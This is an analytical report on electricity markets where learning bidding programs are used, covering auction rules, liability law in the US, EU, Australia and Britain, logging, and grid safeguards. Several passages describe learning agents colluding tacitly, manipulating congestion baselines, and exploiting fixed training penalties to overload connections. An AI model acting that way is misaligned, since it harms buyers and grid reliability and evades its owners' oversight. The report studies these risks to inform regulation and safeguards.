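*Effect of market design on strategic bidding behavior* (Poplavskaya, Lago and de Vries, 2020) compared the two electricity rules in a simulated balancing market based on Austrian data. Three companies each owned four plants with costs between 10 and 75 euros per MWh, and reinforcement-learning programs could bid up to ten times cost. In the joint design, companies set their energy prices a day ahead, together with their capacity bids, while the separate design let them change their energy prices every hour.

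| Average price for extra energy, per MWh | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful bids, either design | €39 | €39 |
| Three learning companies, joint design | €294 | €269 |
| Three learning companies, separate design | €269 | €178 |

Uniform pricing did better in both designs, but even the best result was more than four times the truthful price. With six learning companies instead of three, the pay-as-bid price in the separate design fell only to 225 euros. When one learning company faced five truthful ones, prices ranged from 92 to 108 euros across the designs and rules.

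Caragiannis and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their programs used Hedge, an algorithm that gives more weight to bids that would have earned more in past auctions. In one market, four identical producers with no costs could each meet 30 per cent of demand, so each was pivotal. Under uniform pricing, the price quickly rose to the cap of 800. Under pay-as-bid, it cycled between about 800 and 267 and was much lower on average.

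The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different prices. The Delft figures appear to average the price of the last accepted offer. Under pay-as-bid, only the last seller receives that price, so the figures may overstate what buyers paid. Caragiannis and colleagues averaged the actual payments. The algorithms also differed. Hedge learns from what every other bid it could have made would have earned, whereas the Delft programs learned only from their own results. Until someone runs both kinds of learner in the same market, neither study is a good reason to switch rules. But both show that learners with market power keep prices far above cost under either rule.

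### What VCG guarantees when bidders learn

In each individual auction, VCG guarantees that no bid earns more than a truthful one, however the rivals chose their bids. But other bids may earn just as much. B earns 1,200 euros with any bid between 20 and 70, so a learning program has no reason to settle on the truthful bid of 40. Buyers pay between 6,000 and 7,000 euros, depending on where it settles. C's program earns nothing at any bid above 40, so it has no reason to avoid bidding 1,000.

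Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) proved in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* that a bidding program can fail indefinitely to learn truthful bidding, even under a rule that rewards it. They studied two programs that repeatedly compete for one item under a truthful rule with no random element. If the winner learns at least as fast as the runner-up, the runner-up never learns to bid its true value, because it loses every time and gets too little information to improve its bid. The equivalent in an electricity auction is an idle generator that bids too high and so raises what the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule pays the others.

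Their remedy is to add a little randomness so that every false bid lowers the bidder's average profit. For example, the operator could occasionally draw a price between 0 and 100 euros and buy 10 MWh from C at that price if C's bid is below it. C would earn 45 euros on average by bidding its true cost of 70, 25 euros by bidding 90, and nothing by bidding 1,000. The operator would sometimes pay more than necessary for power, but C's program would have a reason to learn to bid its true cost.

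Ordinary changes in the market can have the same effect. Aggarwal and colleagues note that programs learn to bid truthfully when their values change from one auction to the next, because the ranking of the bidders then changes too. If B's fuel sometimes costs more than C's, C can sometimes win, but it would lose those sales by bidding 1,000. Plants that are almost never needed are the most likely to keep bidding badly.

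Randomness doesn't help if bidders pay each other. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, studied learning programs whose owners let them make such payments. In second-price auctions, the owners had an incentive to use payments, which could lead to full collusion and leave the auctioneer with almost no revenue. Under VCG, A could pay C one euro per auction to bid 1,000, and A would receive an extra 37,200. The model assumes that the programs can pay each other. Power companies might not have a way to do this, but a company that owns both plants doesn't need one.

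VCG removes the incentive to misreport that comes from ordinary market power, but not the incentive that tacit collusion creates in repeated auctions. B may submit a bid that helps A but earns B nothing extra today if A will return the favour tomorrow. If their costs stay the same, A can't return it, because A's bid doesn't affect B's payment while A sells at full capacity. But two batteries or hydro plants whose cost ranking changes from day to day could take turns helping each other without any payment between them. This collusion would last if each valued the future favours enough.

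Efficiency is not guaranteed either, because VCG finds the cheapest dispatch only if bids are truthful. The result that favours pay-as-bid applies only at equilibrium, which learning bidders may never reach. Caragiannis and colleagues leave price guarantees for such bidders as an open problem.

The guarantees that still hold are those that apply to any set of bids. Core payments never leave the operator with a deficit, and a truthful seller with no costs when idle never loses money under either VCG or core payments. The limit on what a seller can gain by misreporting in a single auction also holds whatever its rivals bid. Since locational prices are core payments, an operator could estimate this limit for each seller without changing its payment rule. For B under uniform pricing, the limit is 1,200 euros, the same amount B gains by bidding just under 70.

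## Legal responsibility for what a bidding algorithm does

JPMorgan's traders in California chose their own bids, so investigators could ask what the traders knew. Suppose instead that a learning algorithm, set by its owner only to maximise total profit, finds the same strategy by trial and error. After a few weeks, it bids minus $30 per MWh, buys most of the power back and collects the guaranteed payment. Nobody ordered this, and at first nobody at the company knows about it.

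A regulator has to pursue the owner of a bidding algorithm, the software supplier or an individual trader, because it can't fine the algorithm itself. Its chances of success depend on what it must prove. In the United States, it must show a guilty state of mind; in the European Union, mainly an effect on the market; and in Australia, that a bid misled other participants.

### Intent and recklessness in the United States

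FERC adopted its anti-manipulation rule in 2006, using powers Congress granted after the Enron scandal. To prove a breach, FERC must show that a company used a fraudulent scheme or deceived someone, that it acted with the required state of mind, and that the conduct was connected to electricity trade or transmission under FERC's authority. FERC interprets fraud broadly enough to include actions meant to impair a well-functioning market, so a bid can be fraudulent even if it breaks no specific market rule.

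The required state of mind, called scienter, covers intentional, knowing and reckless conduct, but not ordinary carelessness. FERC modelled the rule on US securities law, where courts generally describe recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates an obvious danger.

In the first weeks of the example, before the accounts arrive, the owner probably has no such state of mind. JPMorgan's two units lost millions of dollars in the market and received several times as much in guaranteed payments, a pattern that anyone reading the monthly statements would notice. Once a manager understands where the money comes from and leaves the program running, FERC can argue that the company is acting knowingly. If nobody reads the statements, FERC has to argue that not reading them was reckless.

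Recklessness is harder to argue when the sums are small. A manager might never notice a program earning an extra $2,000 a day from a badly designed payment, and missing it would look careless at worst. The state-of-mind test therefore gives owners a poor incentive, because the less they know about their program's strategy, the harder it is to penalise them, until their ignorance becomes reckless.

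FERC has two ways around this problem. Companies that it allows to sell at market prices break its rules if they give system operators false or misleading information without having taken due care to prevent it. FERC doesn't have to prove intent under this rule, so the rule would suit cases where a program misreports a plant's minimum running time or available capacity. The rule fits a low price less well, because an offer to sell at minus $30 is a real offer. FERC can also let an operator recover overpayments without proving fault, as it did when California recalculated payments made under its faulty formula. The owner would then lose the profit but pay no penalty.

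### Market effects and algorithmic trading in the European Union

The EU's main law against manipulation in wholesale energy markets is the Regulation on Wholesale Energy Market Integrity and Transparency (REMIT), adopted in 2011 and revised in 2024. Under REMIT, a bid can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. It can also be manipulative if it sets the price at an artificial level, unless the company shows that it had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice.

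Neither of these tests requires intent, although a charge of attempted manipulation does. If the program in the example traded in Europe, a regulator could argue that its very low bids gave a false signal about the plant's cost, even if no one at the company knew. National law governs the fines, so a regulator may still consider the company's fault when setting the penalty.

If the rule doesn't require intent, the dispute is over which prices are artificial. Generator B's bid of 69.99 euros is well above its cost of 40 euros, but B could reply that any seller would bid just below its next competitor. A battery owner could defend almost any price as a forecast of later revenue. A test based on effects can also hold an honest company liable because its software acted on a faulty forecast.

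The 2024 revision of REMIT added duties for algorithmic trading, which it defines almost as the Australian regulator defines auto-bidding. A company that trades this way must have controls that keep its systems resilient, enforce trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. It must test and monitor the systems and ensure that they comply with REMIT. It must also notify its national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. The national regulator can demand a description of the company's strategies, trading limits and tests.

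These duties apply before anything goes wrong, which makes them useful against bidding strategies that nobody told the program to use. A regulator may be unable to show why a program bid as it did, but it can check whether the company tested the program, set limits and monitored the results. But the duties cover the quality of the controls, and a carefully tested program can still learn to exploit a badly designed payment. Britain kept the 2011 version of REMIT when it left the EU, so the new duties did not carry over.

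### Bidding software under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. In electricity, this category covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the supply. The act's preamble describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function.

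Software that detects a dangerous fault and disconnects equipment could qualify as high-risk under the act. Software that only decides the price at which a battery sells electricity normally would not, so its owner would not have to meet the act's requirements for risk management, logging and human oversight. A program that both writes bids and enforces a battery's safety limits is harder to classify. A short script with fixed rules probably isn't AI under the act, because the definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs.

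This boundary depends on what the software does, not on how much harm it could cause. If a shared bidding program made the same mistake at many batteries, the resulting imbalance could strain the grid even though no single copy is a safety component.

Niet, van Est and Veraart (2021), in *Governing AI in Electricity Systems*, found that the European Commission's first draft dealt well with transparency but didn't mention price manipulation in electricity markets or the dominance of a few energy platforms. They suggested that ACER and consumer protection bodies monitor the use of AI in the market, but noted that these bodies lacked the legal grounds to intervene. The revised REMIT has since filled part of the gap left by the draft, because regulators now learn which companies trade by algorithm.

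### Australia's ban on false or misleading bids

Australia's electricity rules prohibit false or misleading bids and rebids. A generator's bid counts as an assurance to other participants that it won't change the bid unless the conditions behind it change. The bid is misleading if the generator has no genuine intention to honour it or no reasonable basis for that assurance. A court may infer this from a pattern of conduct.

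Suppose a program offers 80 MW at $300 every morning and raises the price to $3,800 a few minutes before dispatch on 58 of 60 hot evenings. A new forecast could explain any one of these rebids, but the pattern suggests that the morning offer was never meant to last. That offer may also have discouraged slower plants from starting up. It is unclear what a genuine intention means for a program that recalculates its bid every five minutes. A court would find it easier to ask whether the owner had a reasonable basis for letting others rely on the morning offer.

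The AEMC staff paper *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion* describes a more lenient standard for rebids. According to the staff, generators may rebid based on their own expectations, even if these are neither likely nor reasonable. On that reading, a strange forecast would justify a rebid as long as the company really relied on it.

A bid can be far above cost without being legally misleading. For example, a program that offers capacity at $20,300 in the morning and leaves the offer unchanged has made a truthful bid in the legal sense. The legal standard is therefore much weaker than incentive compatibility, which concerns whether bids reveal true costs.

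| Rule | What the regulator must show | If the owner didn't know about the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| FERC's anti-manipulation rule | Fraud or deception that was intentional, knowing or reckless | No breach unless the ignorance was reckless |
| REMIT's ban on manipulation | A misleading signal or an artificial price | A breach is still possible |
| Australia's ban on false or misleading bids | No genuine intention to honour the bid, or no reasonable basis for it | A breach is possible if the owner had no reasonable basis for the bid |

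A separate Australian law from 2019 prohibits spot market bids that are fraudulent, dishonest or meant to distort prices. According to Tesla (2026), the government has been consulting on a stronger version that would address manipulation across markets. The ban on bids meant to distort prices depends on purpose, so it is again unclear whose purpose counts. The owner of a learning bidder can say they sought only profit, as honest bidders do.

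### Collusion without an agreement

Suppose generators B and C both use learning bidders, and the programs settle on 150 euros without any contact between the owners. Buyers pay more than twice as much as when B undercuts C at 70, but the owners may not have broken competition law. Cartel law in the United States, the EU and Australia generally requires an agreement or other coordination between companies. Companies that only observe and adapt to each other's prices usually stay within the law.

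Legislators had a reason to draw the line there. A court can order companies to stop talking to each other, but if each company decides alone, the court can't easily order it to ignore public prices. High prices were also harder to sustain when human managers had to coordinate without talking, but learning programs may make this easier. The AEMC staff cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by 9 per cent on average after stations adopted algorithmic pricing, and by 29 per cent where two stations shared a postcode. The finding suggests that the effect is not confined to simulations, though it doesn't prove collusion in electricity.

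In 2021 the legal scholar J. Chan examined this problem for Australia's electricity market in the *UNSW Law Journal*. The AEMC staff summarise Chan's argument that Australian competition law does not prohibit algorithmic collusion. It is unclear whether the conduct falls under any of three prohibitions:

- **Cartels.** The ban on cartels requires a contract, arrangement or understanding between competitors, and two programs that adapt to each other may have none of these.
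- **Concerted practices.** This newer ban covers cooperation that falls short of an understanding, but it was written with contact between people in mind.
- **Misuse of market power.** This ban applies to a company with substantial market power, which neither participant may have alone.

Australian courts had also never considered algorithmic pricing under these provisions.

Chan proposed requiring generators that use AI to notify the competition authority, the ACCC, when they change their algorithms. Chan also proposed extending the ban on concerted practices to cover a company if a later economic analysis indicated collusion and the company was aware of the conduct but took no reasonable steps to prevent it.

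The second proposal would work fairly well in the example. If the regulator showed C's owner that a bid of 149.99 would have doubled its profit, the owner would then be aware of the conduct, and a reasonable step would be to let the program take the extra sale. The same analysis would raise no concern about B's bid of 69.99, though such analysis is less reliable for batteries. The awareness requirement may discourage companies from analysing their own programs, unless the law treats an owner as aware of what a reasonable check would have revealed.

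A requirement to report changes to bidding software is harder to apply. The AEMC staff point out that it is unclear what counts as a change, and that a company may not understand what has changed in its own software. A program that updates itself after every auction in a five-minute market changes 288 times a day. Requiring companies to report only new objectives, inputs and training methods would keep the number of reports manageable, but the reports would leave out what the program had learned. The staff also worry that the cost of reporting could discourage useful software and so reduce competition.

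### The Australian regulator's bulletin

On 5 August 2026, the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) set out what it expects of companies in *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services*. The regulator states that a company remains liable for its bids whether a trader, its own software or an outside provider produced them. It considers it riskier to send automated bids straight to the market operator if the company has no way to check or adjust them.

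A company that buys bidding software should vet the supplier, adapt the product to its own plants, monitor or audit its use, and plan for technical failures. These steps reduce the risk of a breach, but the AER does not offer them as a defence if a breach occurs.

The supplier can also be liable if it is directly or indirectly concerned in the client's breach. Australian courts have usually required an accessory to know the essential facts of the breach, so a supplier that did not know what its program was doing would probably not be liable. A supplier that received complaints about misleading rebids and changed nothing would be more likely to be liable.

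The AER also reminds companies that bid rigging and concerted practices can lead to civil or criminal penalties. It expects an outside provider to make each client's bids independently, based on that client's plants, portfolio and commercial aims. This covers the clearest route to collusion through software, where one program maximises the combined profit of, say, ten competing batteries without their owners having to communicate. But independent bids in this sense don't rule out tacit collusion, since two separate programs can each follow their own client's aims and still learn to keep prices high.

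The AER suggests that companies keep a record of the instructions behind each automated rebid, including its triggers and their thresholds. It would accept software-generated logs if they capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs of every bidding decision.

The bulletin has no legal force. Bidders must already submit accurate bids, give reasons for rebids and keep records made at the time, but the bulletin's advice on logs won't be binding until the AER amends its formal guideline on rebidding. The bulletin is also about compliance with existing rules, so a program that withholds cheap capacity, honours its bids and gives accurate reasons for its rebids could follow every recommendation in it.

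### The unfinished guideline review

The binding guideline was meant to change sooner. The AER (2026) opened a review on 3 March and asked for views on automated bidding, battery rebids and AI. Its proposals included labelling automated rebids, and it raised the idea of new duties to test, certify and govern bidding software. Groups with very different interests responded.

Tesla, which supplies bidding software, wanted the same rules for all bidders. It argued that special duties for automated bidders would complicate enforcement and could favour companies that bid by hand. It supported a general ban on misleading or manipulative conduct and on conduct that harms the market's integrity. But it opposed certification, arguing that nobody could model every situation a program might encounter and that waiting for approval could delay urgent bug fixes. It also warned that certification would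 concentrate ownership by reducing the number of companies able to operate batteries in the market. Tesla said that its developers run tests whenever they add code, and that audit logs already show when a person intervened.

Tesla is right that a complete test is impossible, but certification could still be useful if it covered a few dangerous situations, such as a rival undercutting the software's price or a sudden shortage. Tesla's claim that bidding software can explain its own decisions is less certain, because some language models in Tran and Yu's experiments wrote about retaliating against rivals but did not do it.

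Traders also opposed new rules for now. In its submission, *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), the Australian Financial Markets Association, which represents more than 140 companies, asked the regulator to wait for a wider study of algorithmic bidding. Energy ministers have asked the AEMC to lead that study. The association recommended principles from financial markets, where a company that lets clients trade through its systems is responsible for every transaction and must have adequate controls.

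AFMA objected most strongly to supplier liability. It said that such provisions normally apply to getaway drivers, not car manufacturers, and that suppliers might stop selling in Australia. The comparison fits a company that only sells a program, but a supplier that runs the software every day, updates it and bids for several competitors is closer to the driver. Some of AFMA's own members worried about automated bidding, citing late rebids by batteries, uninformative reasons for rebids, and how the programs would behave when the market is under stress.

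In *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), the Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer advocate, thought the proposals would achieve too little. It agreed that the plant's owner should bear the risk of an unlawful bid. The only concrete risk specific to AI bidding that it knew of was implicit collusion. It doubted that labelling automated bids would reduce this risk, because the regulator would still have to process all the bids and a label would at best help it trace a problem afterwards. The centre also considered the proposed duties too vague to enforce and feared they would give a false impression of control.

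The centre instead wants the regulator to have new powers to judge a bid in light of the company's other plants and how concentrated the market is. This would address a weakness, but the regulator still could not always tell whether an owner held a battery back out of caution or to raise the earnings of its other plants.

The review has not produced a new guideline. The AER (2026) postponed further changes because the market operator had proposed pausing a related reform on flexible demand. It plans to reopen the consultation once that reform's timetable is clear, and promised separate guidance on automated bidding in the meantime. In the August bulletin that followed, the AER kept supplier liability despite AFMA's objections. It asked for checks and audits, but not for certification or for labels on automated rebids.

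### British guidance and the limits of individual blame

British policy is at an earlier stage. *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), a review of AI in electricity networks, makes recommendations in four areas, including clear governance for increasing autonomy. It draws on more than 80 survey responses and over 40 expert interviews. The government will respond in a national strategy on AI for clean energy, which may lead to changes in legislation or regulation.

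The UK government has described how hundreds of programs might respond to the same signal and cause a price anomaly that no single decision explains. The rules on individual bids do not solve this problem. A car charger that buys power when the price is low deceives nobody, and its own effect on the price is tiny. If such agents become common, the government expects that asking how a system was set up to make such decisions will be more useful than asking who made a particular one. A regulator would then have to examine what companies have automated, who can overrule the automated systems, and whether anyone can reverse their actions. The government asked for evidence on how to maintain accountability in such cases, with responses due by 6 November 2026.

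The energy regulator, Ofgem, is approaching the problem through assurance, meaning evidence that an AI system does what it should. In June, its paper *AI assurance* (2026) asked companies how they test and monitor AI, including AI used for trading and market operations. Its examples of evidence include decision logs, stress tests, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, independent audits and incident reports. Early discussions had suggested that companies disagree on how much evidence is enough and that methods for monitoring AI in real time are limited.

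Ofgem stressed that the exercise created no new legal requirements. Its *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* proposes that Ofgem issue guidance on good practice alongside its existing advice on AI ethics. The second edition of that advice, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), adds detail on transparency and explainability because companies increasingly use AI agents.

Voluntary guidance can still have legal consequences. If most companies test their bidding programs against known exploits, one that doesn't will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. Britain also has a binding rule in its generation licences, which forbid generators to obtain an excessive benefit when congestion limits competition. A regulator applying that condition can look at the price and the cost, without having to establish intent or ask whether a person or a program chose the bid.

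### What bids, logs and code can prove

Bids are the best evidence of effects, because a regulator can change a suspicious bid and rerun the auction to see what difference the bid made. This comparison can support a case under REMIT, and bids that change in the same way day after day can support one under Australia's rule. Bids are much weaker evidence of what a company knew or whether it had an agreement with anyone.

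Learning bidders may leave some additional evidence. According to the AEMC staff, some proposed detection methods use learning programs' experiments with alternative bids. If a program occasionally undercuts its rivals, the regulator can observe whether they retaliate. These experiments fade as training ends, so the evidence may be most limited when high prices have become stable.

Logs can show why a bid changed. Suppose a company says it raised its price because of a new weather forecast, but the log shows that the weather input stayed the same and a competitor's expected output fell. The regulator then has good evidence that the stated reason was false. It would also have reason to investigate market power, since the program was responding to the fall in the competitor's expected output.

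How much a log explains depends on the type of bidder:

| Type of bidder | What a complete log can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Which rule produced the bid | Why the owner chose the rule |
| Optimiser | The forecast, the limits and the calculated bid | Whether the owner biased the forecast |
| Neural network trained by trial and error | The inputs, the bid and the version of the program | Which strategy the program has learned |

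For the last type, the decision logic that the AER wants companies to record may consist of millions of numbers that no inspector can interpret. The useful records are a saved copy of each version, its reward and its training conditions. A reward that includes competitors' profits would be strong evidence of planned coordination, but one that includes only the owner's profit does little to rule out collusion, because programs in simulations have learned to collude with that objective.

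Inspecting the code has the same limitation. The AEMC staff cite work by the economist Matteo Courthoud showing that a list of an algorithm's inputs may not reveal whether it can learn to collude. Another proposal is to retrain the program and check whether high prices return, but companies can't reasonably be asked to erase an expensive program for an inspection. The regulator can instead test how a saved copy reacts to being undercut. A strong result would prove that the program punishes undercutting, but not that its owner intended it to.

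Evidence of what people knew has to come from records other than the code, such as alerts, test reports, messages and profit statements. AEMC staff say Australian companies should already record who authorised a bidding strategy and the basis for it. They also say companies must always have staff available to respond to dispatch instructions, so leaving an automated bidder without a trader overnight breaks the rules. An investigator who finds that a manager received three warnings about an unusual payment and ignored them has a much stronger case for recklessness than one who has only the code.

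Storage shouldn't be an obstacle. A 10-kilobyte log for each of Australia's 73 million bids in 2025 would total 730 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Saved copies of large models would need more space, but companies wouldn't have to save a new one for every bid. Analysing the records is harder, and many companies may not have usable ones yet. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert said that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. The expert was discussing utilities' AI in general, and specialised bidding companies may keep better records.

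Regulators can examine these logs in confidence. Publishing them would reveal commercial strategies and could help competitors coordinate. Fines for missing records also need to exceed the profit from the conduct those records would expose. Otherwise, a company is better off without the records.

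## Technical safeguards for grid reliability

Investigators read logs and impose fines after a bidder has acted, but an overloaded line can fail within minutes. A reliable grid therefore needs safeguards that work whatever a bidder intends. Engineers can build them into the dispatch software, each device's grid connection, prices or the bidding program.

### Network limits in the dispatch

Suppose the 80 MW connection from west to east in the three-generator example is a pair of lines that can carry 80 MW each. Together they could carry 160 MW, but if one failed, its flow would shift to the other. Security-constrained dispatch therefore limits the total to 80 MW. In general, it finds the cheapest outputs *q* for which

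−*F*ₖ ≤ *H*ₖ(*q* − *d*) ≤ *F*ₖ for every *k*.

Here *d* is demand at each point of the network, *H*ₖ converts local surpluses and shortages into line flows, and *F*ₖ is the set of line limits. Each *k* stands for one condition of the network, either intact or with a particular line out of service.

The software won't schedule more than 80 MW from west to east, whatever A and B bid. This protection doesn't depend on truthful bids, but it costs 600 euros an hour in the example and gives C the market power that bid mitigation has to contain.

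The software enforces only the limits in its model. Market models usually leave out voltage, so a schedule can pass every check and still cause a voltage problem like the one in Spain. The software also relies on what participants report about their plants. If a company offers flexibility that doesn't exist, as the Austrian regulator alleges, the software will treat an insecure schedule as secure.

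Market clearing can also miss devices that react to prices without bidding. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a set of five simulated markets for learning bidders, gives a typical day-ahead clearing problem that enforces every line limit but treats demand as fixed. Suppose home batteries in the east respond to a price drop by charging at 15 MW. If western plants supply the extra power, the connection carries 95 MW until the next dispatch. The operator could keep 15 MW free for such changes in demand, but replacing that much of B's output with C's would cost 450 euros an hour.

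The operator could also adjust prices according to how customers actually respond. Cavraro, Bernstein and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior*, prove that such a feedback method can be stable and close to optimal even when the operator's model of its customers is uncertain. But feedback corrects an error only after it appears, and by then a line may already be overloaded. Requiring large fleets to bid in advance would more directly reduce the operator's uncertainty about how they will respond.

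### Ramp limits and random delays

In an earlier example, 20 batteries of 50 MW each switched from full charging to full discharging within a minute, faster than gas plants could reduce their output. A ramp limit of 10 MW a minute on each battery would slow the fleet to the 200 MW a minute that the gas plants can match.

Under the limit, each battery would deliver 7.5 MWh less in the first ten minutes. If that energy is worth 60 euros per MWh more now than at another time, each owner loses 450 euros. The limit also stops working as the fleet grows, since 40 batteries could again outpace the gas plants while staying within it. And it has to exempt batteries that respond to the grid's frequency, because their speed makes them useful in an emergency.

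Random delays stagger when small devices switch. In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require car chargers to wait a random time of up to 10 minutes by default. Chargers must also support delays of up to 30 minutes and allow the maximum to be changed remotely.

The same regulations define weekday peak hours as 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm. According to BSI's *Smart EV charging regulations requirements*, chargers must avoid these hours by default, though owners can override this. The default gives cars a shared starting time of 10 pm. If a million cars start charging then at 7 kW each, demand jumps by 7,000 MW. A random delay of up to 10 minutes spreads this increase to 700 MW a minute, with an average wait of 5 minutes. A delay of up to 30 minutes spreads it to about 233 MW a minute, with an average wait of 15 minutes. Demand still rises by the full 7,000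 MW once all the cars are charging, so the delay helps keep the grid's frequency stable but does little for an overloaded local cable.

The delay doesn't apply when a charger responds to a demand-response signal, according to ev.energy, which sells charging software. This exception makes sense because a slow response would be worth less to the operator. But it also lets a company switch every charger it controls at the same moment, which automated bidding makes more likely. A ramp limit on the company's whole fleet would prevent this.

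### Fallback schedules and disconnection

Chargers must also keep charging if they lose their network connection, according to BSI. Drivers need this, but if a million chargers lost the same cloud service, they could all start at once. A safer fallback would be for each charger to follow the last schedule it received, then switch to its default hours after a random delay. Following outdated prices for a while would cost its owner little.

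Disconnection rules protect equipment from dangerous voltages and frequencies, but they can also make a disturbance worse, as they did in Spain. If 1,000 MW of solar plants all disconnect at the same voltage, the grid loses 1,000 MW at once. If the plants are split into ten groups of 100 MW with slightly different settings, the first disconnections may be enough to end the disturbance, or reserves may have time to respond. However, some plants then have to withstand abnormal voltages for longer, which requires sturdier equipment.

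An operator may want to disconnect a battery whose software is misbehaving. If the battery is discharging at 500 MW, disconnecting it creates a 500 MW shortage. Ordering it to reduce output steadily to zero is safer, if the battery's controls can do this without the bidding software.

### Charging for reserves and congestion

A ramp limit slows batteries even when reserves are cheap. The operator could instead bill each battery's owner for the reserves the battery makes necessary. In the example with 20 batteries, a battery that switches in one minute instead of ten adds 90 MW to the surplus that reserves have to absorb. If reserves cost 10 euros per MW, the owner would pay 900 euros for switching quickly, so it is better to switch slowly and lose 450 euros. If reserves cost 2 euros per MW, the owner would pay 180 euros and switch quickly, which is also cheaper for the system.

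The charge may fail during a price spike. If the delayed energy is worth 1,000 euros per MWh more now than later, slowing down costs the battery 7,500 euros, so it will pay the 900-euro charge instead. If all 20 batteries do the same, the surplus again exceeds the operator's reserves. A higher charge could prevent this, but the operator would have to set it before the batteries move. Charges therefore suit problems that the system can absorb, but if exceeding a limit could cause a blackout, a physical restriction is needed as well.

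Congestion is easier to manage when prices respond to demand from automated devices. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) simulates a local grid in which half of all households charge a car according to real-time prices. The local import peak is 260 per cent higher than without electric cars if charging has no effect on prices, but only 5 per cent higher if wholesale prices respond. The paper concludes that this weakens the case for staggered tariffs and limits on charging power, except in areas with more electric cars than the national average. Charging in those areas can overload local cables without moving the national price much.

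The effect also weakens when part of the price doesn't respond. According to *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new* (2026), home batteries all charge at full power if the price would still be low enough to make storage profitable after the entire national fleet had done so. This can happen around midday on sunny days. In simulations that the paper cites, a fixed time-of-use tariff produced the same local peak as prices set without accounting for charging, even though the tariff was derived from equilibrium prices. Simple tariffs are easier for customers to understand, but they bring back the simultaneous response.

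Paying device owners to relieve congestion is riskier than charging them for causing it. Pan and colleagues studied a market in which a local network operator pays companies with batteries to relieve an overloaded line. The companies' learning programs planned extra charging that added to the load, so the operator had to buy more relief. The share of periods in which it bought relief rose from 5.0 to 18.7 per cent with 24 companies, and from 4.9 to 15.4 per cent with 34. The programs learned this form of baseline manipulation from their own profits alone. The increase largely disappeared when the operator excluded the extra charging from its estimate of how much relief it needed.

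### Penalties and hard limits in the agent

A learning bidder can also carry limits of its own. Let *r*ₜ be its profit in interval *t* and *c*ₜ the amount by which it exceeds a limit. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) gives the standard constrained objective, which is to choose the strategy π that maximises

*J*ᵣ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ], subject to *J*꜀(π) = E[Σ γᵗ*c*ₜ] ≤ *d*.

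E is the expected value, γ is the weight on later intervals and *d* is the total violation the designer permits. Many designers use a simpler method and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, so the program maximises the sum of *r*ₜ − λ*c*ₜ.

With a fixed penalty, the program profits from exceeding the limit whenever the extra revenue is greater than the penalty. Suppose a battery may deliver 50 MW to the grid but its equipment can deliver 60 MW, and the penalty λ is 1,000 euros per MWh. At a price of 80 euros per MWh, exceeding the limit loses money. At 5,000 euros per MWh, delivering the extra 10 MW for an hour earns 50,000 euros and incurs a penalty of 10,000 euros, which exists only in training and is never paid to anyone. The program therefore learns to overload its connection when power is scarcest and the grid has the least room for error.

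A designer could set λ above the market's price cap, but a very large penalty can obscure the differences in profit that the program needs to learn from. The voltage-control framework instead adjusts λ during training according to the violations that occur. This automates the search for a sufficient penalty, but the constraint still applies to a total, so a program with an allowance of 1 MWh a day could use all of it in the evening peak. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) has the same weakness in its test with buildings that share a grid connection, because it limits their average combined use. Setting *d* to zero would rule out every violation in theory, but training only approximates the solution.

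A hard limit prevents the program from taking forbidden actions. An action mask removes those actions before the program chooses one, and a projection changes a forbidden request into a permitted one. *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) enforces the plant's operating range directly and penalizes the original request only as a secondary safeguard.

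*Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection* (Chen, Kuo and Ou, 2026) tests two protections, an action mask and a projection, by switching them off one at a time for a simulated 10 MWh battery, using New York prices from spring 2020. With the mask, the battery broke no ramp limits and earned $18.04 per fortnight. Without the mask, about a third of the program's hourly requests were infeasible. The projection corrected all of them, and profit fell slightly to $17.28. With neither protection, the battery broke its ramp limit about 23 times in 20 simulated fortnights and earned $14.31.

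The protections did not reduce the program's earnings in this test, but the team removed them only after training. A program trained without them might have made fewer infeasible requests. A conventional planner with the same forecasts earned $22.94, more than any version of the program.

### Learning to respect shared limits

A mask works well for a battery's own charge level because the battery can measure it. But whether a line or voltage limit is breached depends on what every nearby device is doing, and no single agent can observe them all.

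*PowerZooJax* shows how much a shared limit can cost when a single program controls which of 54 power plants run on a simulated transmission network.

| Method | Operating cost per day | Half-hours with an overloaded line | Half-hours short of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, rewarded only for low cost | £1.58m | 36% | 7% |
| Cheapest plants first | £2.89m | 12% | 1% |
| Learning with adaptive penalties | £3.50m | 6% | 0% |
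| All plants running | £4.34m | 3% | 0% |

The first program looks cheap because its cost excludes the consequences of overloading lines. The program with adaptive penalties eliminated reserve shortages and cost 19 per cent less than running every plant, but no method met the target of zero overloads. When the team reduced all line limits by 15 per cent, the overload rate with adaptive penalties rose to 16 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when every plant ran.

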